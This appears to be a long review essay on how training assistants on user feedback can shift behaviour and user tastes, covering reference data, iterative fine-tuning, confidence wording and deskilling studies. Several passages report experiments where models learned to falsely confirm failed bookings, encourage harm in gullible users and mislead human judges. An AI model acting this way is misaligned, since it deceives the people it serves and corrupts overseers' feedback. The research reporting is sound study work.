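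Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data come from users' picks, any single kind of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead. If the example started with 0.4 on confidence and 0.6 on hedging, hedging would take over instead. In one of their tests, an image model began with about 10% aeroplanes. With simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share passed 95% within 20 rounds, and with users who preferred cats, the model moved toward cats. The users' tastes changed very slowly in these runs, and letting them change faster delayed the takeover.

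### What outside data does

Developers can prevent a takeover by mixing in reference data, meaning examples from outside the loop that stay the same from round to round. If a fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from users' picks, and $r_x$ is the share of style $x$ in the reference data, the first equation becomes

$$q_x' = (1-\eta)\,r_x + \eta\,\frac{q_x e^{\tau w_x}}{\sum_y q_y e^{\tau w_y}}.$$

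Suppose the reference answers are half confident and half hedged. Near an even split, a small lead for confident answers is multiplied by $\eta(1+\tau/2)$ once tastes have caught up with the output. With a sharpness $\tau$ of 1, this factor is $1.5\eta$, which is below 1 when $\eta$ is below two thirds, meaning that reference answers make up more than a third of the training data. The assistant then returns to an even split from any starting point. When reference answers make up half the data, the confident share in the example never rises above 54%.

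The users' tastes also end up at an even split, although they began with a preference for confidence. Whoever assembles the reference data therefore chooses the final taste, and the data doesn't preserve the tastes people had at the start.

Wei and colleagues prove a general theorem to this effect, but its condition is extremely strict because it has to cover the worst case. With a sharpness of 1, the theorem guarantees a single stable outcome only if reference data makes up more than 99.7% of the training data. With a sharpness of 5, which they use in their experiments, the guarantee requires that fewer than one item in ten billion come from users. The experiments are a better guide to how much reference data is enough. The image model stayed close to an even mix with 90% reference data, and with 50% the aeroplanes levelled off at about half of the output.

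### When models learn from their own answers

Real training may not follow these equations very closely. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, trained new models on their answers, and repeated this for several cycles. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The seven traits included sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a gushing mysticism they call "bliss". Another language model scored each trait out of 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later.

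When the new models simply imitated the old ones' answers or documents, traits mostly faded or stayed level. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs with documents. They also rarely grew with chat answers, and small changes in the setup could stop the growth. In one case, optimism grew with 24 initial examples but died out with 26. Models whose traits grew also tended to degrade, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

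This conflicts less with Wei and colleagues than it seems to, because nobody in those runs was choosing among the answers. Imitation alone gives a trait no advantage, so if users in the two-style example picked at random ($\tau = 0$), the shares wouldn't change there either.

The direct preference optimisation runs are more relevant. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred and, in the main version, the original model's answer as rejected. When each cycle continued from the previous model, amplification was reliable. Optimism and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly at all. The models remained fairly coherent, although their sentences got shorter.

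Most of this amplification disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model. The amplification also required a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Restarting seems to work somewhat like reference data, since it keeps bringing the model back toward something the loop hasn't changed. Whether an assistant drifts toward what its users like may therefore depend a good deal on whether its developer keeps training the same model or starts afresh.

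These experiments were small. The preference runs used a 4-billion-parameter model and mostly 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. They also left out sycophancy, which Roe and colleagues consider a natural candidate for amplification because users may consistently reward agreement. The rule that the latest answer always wins assumes that users never tire of a trait, but real users would probably tire of mystical replies after reading many of them.

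### What only data can supply

Huang and Vishnoi lack estimates of how fast a skill fades while someone delegates and how quickly that person delegates more when the AI does well. They propose to estimate both from records of which tasks people delegate and from occasional, randomly chosen tasks that people must do alone. They also assume that people can tell whether their own work or the AI's is better, which is far more plausible for code than for a contract summary.

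Aouad and colleagues need to know what people do with the effort an assistant saves them. If a student uses the saved time for harder problems, her total practice may not fall. Researchers would have to record time and effort as well as results, since two people can hand in similar essays after very different amounts of work.

The threshold that Park and colleagues report depends on how people's skills fade over time and whether they recover. A single test after a period of AI use can't distinguish a slow, steady decline from the start of a collapse. Telling them apart takes repeated tests, including some after people have gone back to working alone.

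Wei and colleagues assume that people come to like what they are shown. Some may instead get bored with it or turn against it. To test the assumption, researchers could give one group confident answers and another hedged answers for several weeks, and then have both groups rate the same set of confident and hedged answers.

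## Experiments that train models on user feedback

In the preference runs by Roe and colleagues, the latest model's answer always won, regardless of its content. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead used feedback from simulated users to study what a language model would learn to do to win their approval.

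The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by another language model, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tried.

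In two of the settings, users already knew what they wanted to hear. Some told a chatbot therapist that they had a strong urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them. Others asked loaded political questions. The model learned to encourage the first group and to agree with the second group's opinions, even the most extreme ones. These users were easy to satisfy from the start, so the model only had to learn what they liked.

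In the third setting, the model comes closer to steering its users. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and decided after hearing the model's advice. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. It does show a model learning to influence a person because of how she will rate it afterwards, though the rating comes only one message later.

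In the fourth setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. When the model admitted the failure, users tended to give it a thumbs down. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

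A false flight confirmation wins approval only until the user reaches the airport, and she still wants her flight. Talking her out of the flight is closer to what the recommender models predict, because someone who no longer wants a flight can't be disappointed at not getting one. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began discouraging users instead. A filter that catches false statements may therefore leave in place the incentive to change what people want.

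### Finding the users who are easiest to please

Most people would probably not give positive feedback to a therapy chatbot that encouraged them to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such "gameable" feedback. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

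Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Similarly, a study of people that reported only the average change among an assistant's users could easily miss a large change in one user out of fifty.

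The experiment provides much less evidence about slow changes. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and no user came back for another session, so users' standards could not fall from one session to the next. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with the short version. They attribute this to a weak training method. A better method might still produce a strategy that takes many sessions to work.

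The researchers also wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. They argue, reasonably, that their result matters even if only a small minority of real users have such weaknesses. The larger models they tested, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. So if real users have a weakness that shows up within a message or two, a model can learn to exploit it during training.

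### Wrong answers that convince human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge a Python program, which they could run.

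For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest official tests, because students in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

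| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before training. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

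The judges did not need to lower their standards for this to happen. They wanted correct answers throughout and earned more for spotting them. But a company that recorded only approval would see people accepting more wrong answers and might conclude that they had become less demanding. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

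Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the passage results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They checked the code and found that training had cut each passage to its first 482 tokens (words or parts of words), when the average passage has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no sound way to reward correct answers.

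Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics, including Carroll, who also worked on the booking and therapy experiments, still think that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They argue that this experiment greatly exaggerates how much ordinary training leads models to act on that incentive.

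*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that such cuts are common in training software and that people short of time can't check a long article either. The second point describes many users well, but it doesn't explain why a developer would train a model to answer questions about a text it can't see.

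The critique is also incomplete. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judging, so nobody knows how persuasive the new model is in the 28% of cases where it is wrong. They found that roughly a third of the programming problems were also too long, but would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there. The programming result is therefore better supported than the passage result. The passage result is still informative about requests where neither the model nor its grader can determine what is true, so training can reward only how true an answer sounds.

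Training on users' complaints may be safer than training on their approval. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, took real ChatGPT conversations and marked the replies users had objected to as rejected and a new attempt at each as preferred. Training on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of real requests from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method that imitated replies users had liked lowered the score to 37.9, although the two methods also differ in other ways. But training on complaints depends on users complaining, so the data would leave out those who no longer complain because their standards have fallen.

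### Fifteen generations of social chat

Meta has openly trained chat models for engagement on a large scale. Nie and colleagues describe 15 generations of the model behind its social chat characters. Meta released eight of them to users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between mid-2024 and April 2025. In seven-day randomised tests, seven of the eight beat the model then in use. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people engage during the week, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they engage if they engage at all.

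The team trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: write again within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, or leave written feedback. They relied on only two of these predictions, whether the user would write again and whether they would give a thumbs up. For each message from real traffic, a model wrote several replies, and the one with the highest score could become a training example. The main score was based on the choices of trained annotators, who had picked the more engaging of two replies. A later reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model's own replies, improving one reply at a time and treating the conversation up to that point as fixed.

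Nie and colleagues chose not to use the users' signals directly as the reward at that stage. People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or saying good night, so predicting a thumbs up favours flattery. They seldom give one to a clarifying question, so it also favours long answers over asking what the user meant. The researchers write that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning "remains an open research question".

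Their twelfth version shows what can happen when a model is trained too hard to raise a score. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. Real users engaged no more regularly, and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The replies also contained many more emojis. The team now tries to keep that preference rate below 65%. It is mildly reassuring that users didn't come to prefer replies fitted so closely to the score, though they had only a week to get used to them.

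The characters also improved in other ways as engagement rose, so users were not simply putting up with worse ones. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, and needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Some abilities did suffer. The last version before launch scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics benchmark, against 68.0% for the general Llama model of the same size, but few people use Instagram characters for mathematics.

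The seven-day tests couldn't have detected a slow fall in standards. Each compared two models on similar groups of users in the same week. If a year of chatting had made users less demanding, both groups would have changed, and the comparison would have hidden most of the effect. To detect a slow fall, researchers would have to keep some users on an old model for months, then ask everyone to judge the same replies.

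### The GPT-4o update and what OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a general assistant, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, including some to memory, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Users had the full update for only a few days, which is too short a time to learn much about how it might have changed them.

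User feedback may have contributed a lot to GPT-4o's success even before that. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that describes training on the choices ChatGPT users made between two responses, millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices reportedly showed little improvement in science or reasoning. That resembles what Wen and colleagues found, although people may have liked things about those versions that a science test doesn't measure.

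Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Some of them protested that its successor was cold. If GPT-4o changed these users at all, it seems to have made them harder to satisfy with other models.

Return visits also seem to have mattered. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* report that one candidate for the April update won its live tests because people came back more often. OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns in these tests. Platformer describes a study in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour, and said they were more likely to ask those chatbots for advice again. Ratings and return visits may therefore both favour flattery, which would make it hard to use either to check the other.

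*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing models by live tests optimises them for retention even if retention isn't part of any training reward. The argument is sound, but the pressure is probably weak, because choosing among a handful of models provides far less information about what keeps people coming back than millions of rated replies do. Frequent updates strengthen the pressure, and the post lists five announced changes affecting one person's ChatGPT in October 2025.

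In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward changing users so that they don't regret it, as with Alice and her junk food.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that people whom ChatGPT really helped would want it to do more for them and would keep subscribing. The company would therefore welcome growing reliance, provided that the help is real. The Mainstream (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told teams to rely more on one-click feedback from users and less on professional reviewers. If this secondhand report is right, users' approval now has more influence on training.

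### Which conditions these products meet

The recommender result needs five conditions to hold together. The table compares them with what the training experiments and the two companies' accounts show.

| Condition | Social chat at Meta | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences move with exposure | Not measured | Not measured |
| The easier state is within reach | Not measured; users engaged less with one over-trained version | Not measured; harder to reach where users can check answers |
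| The reward counts under the changed preference | Partly: user signals help select training replies, and engagement decides releases | Partly: thumbs entered the reward in April 2025, and live tests include usage |
| The horizon is long enough | One reply in training, one week in release tests | Return over months is tracked, but no account shows training on it |
| Training can discover the strategy | Only in simulation, within two replies | Only in simulation, within two replies |

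These practices come closest to rewarding reliance, since both companies look at usage when they choose which model to release. A taste for confident answers comes second, since both also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies in training.

No experiment has yet trained an assistant on one person's approval over many sessions and checked whether it learned to make that person less demanding. A first version could be fairly cheap if it used Williams and colleagues' simulated users. Researchers could give these users a standard that drops after a run of easy answers, then test whether the assistant learns to cause the drop, both when it is sudden and when it is gradual. This would show whether an assistant can learn the strategy, but only experiments on people can show whether their standards would fall.

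## Experiments on confident and correct answers

Users' thumbs-up ratings can feed into training, so it matters whether people give them to correct answers or to confident ones. Several experiments suggest that confident wording already carries considerable weight ($c$) in people's judgements. It is much less clear whether that weight grows with use relative to the weight of correctness ($b$), as drift would require. No study appears to have followed the same people's ratings of confident and hedged answers as they used an assistant over time. The closest experiments track trust instead, and they suggest that how it changes depends largely on whether people find out when the assistant was wrong.

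### How far people trust confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Most participants knew too little to answer the questions themselves. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which users of a chat product don't normally see.

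In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right one at least 75% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure" and varied in length. People trusted an answer more the surer it sounded. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates were noticeably better in cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. Paying attention to confident wording is therefore reasonable when the wording carries information, and a large $c$ isn't necessarily a mistake.

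In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages: English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The models also added a phrase to each answer to show how sure they were. Across languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with about half for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model.

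The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
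|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated share both wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. Nobody in the experiment followed a wrong answer, because participants never saw the answers. The estimate could be too high for questions where a wrong answer would look odd to the reader.

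The Japanese results are the most interesting for drift. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in any other language tested, but the same speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues had thought this might happen, because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that a hedge conveys less. How people interpret a hedge may therefore depend on how often they encounter one. By the same reasoning, assistants that rarely hedge could make each hedge sound more alarming. But people acquire the habits of a language over a lifetime, and nobody has shown that a few months with an assistant would have a similar effect.

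### Correct answers, invented answers and refusals

An assistant that doesn't know the answer can also decline to give one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 American adults rate 18 replies to general questions. Some replies were correct, and others were plausible but made-up answers that the researchers had models write for the study. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals.

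People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, correct answers scored about 0.75 points above invented ones, while unexplained refusals scored about 1.2, barely above the minimum. Participants rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they preferred an answer they somewhat doubted to no answer. Explaining the refusals raised satisfaction with them to 1.9 when there were two, but had no clear effect when there were four.

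Participants who got no refusals rated their satisfaction at 3.38 on average, even though half of the answers they saw were false. Those who got two refusals with reasons averaged 3.21. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but a company that chose between assistants on satisfaction would have a reason to prefer one that never refuses.

Meeting refusals didn't significantly change satisfaction with the correct or the invented answers. This is modest evidence against one way drift might work. If refusals made people more eager for any definite answer, those who had met them should have liked the invented answers more. If refusals taught people to value caution, they might have liked the invented answers less, or trusted a refusing assistant's answers more. Nahar and colleagues found neither effect. But participants met at most four refusals in a session of about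 17 minutes, and the random order made it impossible to test whether a refusal affected the rating of the next answer.

### How the preference reaches the assistant

If judges tend to choose confident answers, a reward model can predict their choices better by scoring confident wording higher, especially on questions where it can't identify the right answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct.

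All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained on such scores would be rewarded for sounding sure even when it had good reason for doubt.

The researchers removed much of this preference without retraining the models. They compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers and, before the model gave its score, subtracted the part that distinguished them. Afterwards, every model preferred direct wording on questions it could judge correctly and hedged wording on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on the general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. A developer can therefore weaken the reward for confidence without changing users' tastes.

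Reward models' preferences can also differ from people's. Several newer reward models penalised long answers, even correct ones, whereas people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted long explanations more. The models' developers had tried to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues didn't test whether assistants pick up these preferences, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides some evidence. It compared six openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning made the models slightly more accurate, but it widened the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy by 13 percentage points. Putting the questions in chat format widened it by almost three more. The models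 were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied the same one.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that traced overconfidence to reward models biased toward confident answers. Their own comparison can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the rest of the tuning, and it measures the model's confidence in an answer more than the tone of the reply.

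Assistants could also learn to bluff without anyone liking confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a test with one point for a right answer and none for anything else rewards a guess over "I don't know". The paper suggests announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects to score

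$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes a similar correction during training, by adding a penalty for high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. If assistants sound too sure, their makers' tests may be as much to blame as their users' ratings.

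### A constant preference is enough

Even where ratings are to blame, users' tastes may not have changed. In a hypothetical example, a user compares answers from two assistants whose mistakes are independent. The careful one is right 80% of the time and always hedges, while the confident one is right 70% of the time and never hedges. Leaving wording aside, the odds are 3 to 1 that she picks the right answer if only one is right, and even otherwise. Confident wording doubles the odds that she picks the confident assistant's answer.

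| Which answers are right | How often | Odds for the confident answer, without the bonus | With the bonus | Chance she picks it, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 62% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Only the careful one | 24% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Only the confident one | 14% | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

Without the bonus, the confident but less accurate assistant would win 47.5% of comparisons. With it, the confident assistant wins 63%, and would still win most comparisons at any accuracy above about 19%. Even if the user were much better at spotting the right answer, and picked it at odds of 20 to 1, the confident assistant would still win most comparisons at any accuracy above about 56%.

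The bonus matters so much because in most comparisons both answers are right or both are wrong, so the user can't choose between them by correctness. If both assistants became very accurate, nearly all comparisons would be like this, and the user would choose by wording more often without caring about it any more than before.

Drift would mean that the bonus itself grew. If a year of use raised it from doubling the odds to tripling them, the confident assistant would win 71% of comparisons, and $c/b$ would rise from $\ln 2/\ln 3$, or 0.63, to 1.

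### Whether people learn to discount confidence

People can quickly learn to discount an overconfident AI if they see its mistakes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch coloured dots for a second, read an AI's claim about which colour was more common, along with its confidence figure, and judge whether the claim was right. Participants got feedback after each of 50 trials. The two colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

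People working with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong claims in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong claims and 92% of its right ones. Learning was harder when high confidence signalled a wrong answer, and 44% of that group never really mastered the pattern.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the equation

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=k+w\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

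where $p$ is the AI's stated confidence, $v$ is the chance that a person gives it of being right, $k$ is general trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the stated figure. With the overconfident AI, trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from roughly 0.6 to 2.8. By these figures, people at first took a stated 60% to mean about 70%, and by the end to mean about 32%. A stated 90% went from meaning about 87% to meaning about 99%.

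So people trusted the AI less overall but responded more strongly to differences in its confidence, because those differences were informative in this task. An experimenter who measured only the response to confidence might have concluded that people were acquiring a taste for confident answers.

People seem to need feedback to learn whether to trust an AI assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser. In the early conversations, an AI assistant always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong one in others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and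 the two assistants were about equally persuasive.

Reliance in these experiments tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building up as they got to know a good assistant. The assistants differed in accuracy, not tone, so the results don't isolate the effect of confident wording. But they suggest that someone who asks for summaries of contracts, and rarely learns which ones were wrong, could keep trusting a bad assistant even if her standards hadn't changed.

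People who discover an AI's confident mistakes can become harder to satisfy for some time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to ten cents on whether a simulated AI was right. After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five confident wrong answers in a row and then 45 more ordinary questions. That group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only ordinary questions, and its bets stayed lower even after dozens of answers with sensible confidence figures. Right answers given with too little confidence damaged trust less.

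When the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes, people's ability to judge the AI partly recovered toward the end, but their willingness to bet on it did not. Confident errors in mathematics also made people more wary of trivia answers, and vice versa. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) had found a milder version of this pattern, in which trust in an accurate AI grew as people saw its results but dropped after an error that caused them a loss.

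These results are the opposite of what the prediction about confidence implies, at least when people get prompt feedback and have money at stake. Much less is known about ordinary use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that most studies of trust in language models use fixed tasks or controlled conditions, so it is unclear how people adjust after encountering made-up answers in daily life.

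### Whether an assistant's confidence rubs off

An assistant may also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people guessed from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, 40 alongside an AI, and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and about 80% confident on average. People's confidence moved toward the AI's and stayed closer to it when they guessed alone again, although their unaided accuracy remained around 64%. Among people who got feedback on each guess, the lasting effect was not statistically significant.

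Most participants were overconfident to begin with, but less confident than the AI, so when their confidence moved toward the AI's, they became worse judges of their own accuracy. When the AI acted as an adviser, people who misjudged their own accuracy more were less likely to follow its advice, whether good or bad. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that confidence picked up from an AI can reduce reliance on it.

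A single exposure can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people could revise their answers to reasoning questions after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by about six or seven percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. They initially overestimated their accuracy by about four points, and seeing the model's answer roughly doubled that overestimate. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, the overestimate was nearly triple its initial size, and accuracy did not improve significantly further.

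Writing with an assistant, by contrast, seems to lower self-confidence. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked people turn by turn as they wrote with a language model. On a seven-point scale, their belief in their own ability fell by about 0.12 points per turn, while their trust in the model rose by about 0.11, mainly among those who had started with little trust. An essay has no answer key, so these writers couldn't easily check whether their growing trust was justified. They may well let the model write more of their next essay, even if their taste for a confident tone hasn't grown.

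## Experiments that take the assistant away

If someone's writing skill declines while an AI model does more of the work, the essays they produce together may stay just as good. To measure her own skill, researchers have to test her without the model. In the usual experiment, they randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an AI assistant, then test everyone without one. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a difference in test results should come from how they practised.

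An assistant can improve people's work while they use it but leave them worse at the same task without it, so assisted results alone can mislead. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students mathematics problems to practise. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the third group. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the third group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

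*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher lectured, students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems. Both practice and exam counted towards their grades, so they had reason to try. Most GPT Base users just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the hints or the better accuracy protected learning.

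### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people kept trying. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had each solution, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

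| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious problem with uneven exclusions. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, in order to leave out people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

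If both groups started with the same share of people who should have been dropped, about 44 such people remained in the AI group. If those 44 solved none of the test problems, the other 141 would have averaged about 75%, slightly better than the control group, and the assistant would have done no harm. This assumption is extreme, but the possibility means the first experiment can't establish much by itself.

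Liu and colleagues saw the problem and fixed it in the second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the test. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group still did worse than the control group (78% against 85%).

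The reading experiment gave 201 people pairs of short texts with multiple-choice questions, five for practice and three for the test. Both differences were significant. However, only the control group had a sidebar with tips on answering such questions. The tips were fairly obvious, such as reading the question first, but they may account for a small part of the differences.

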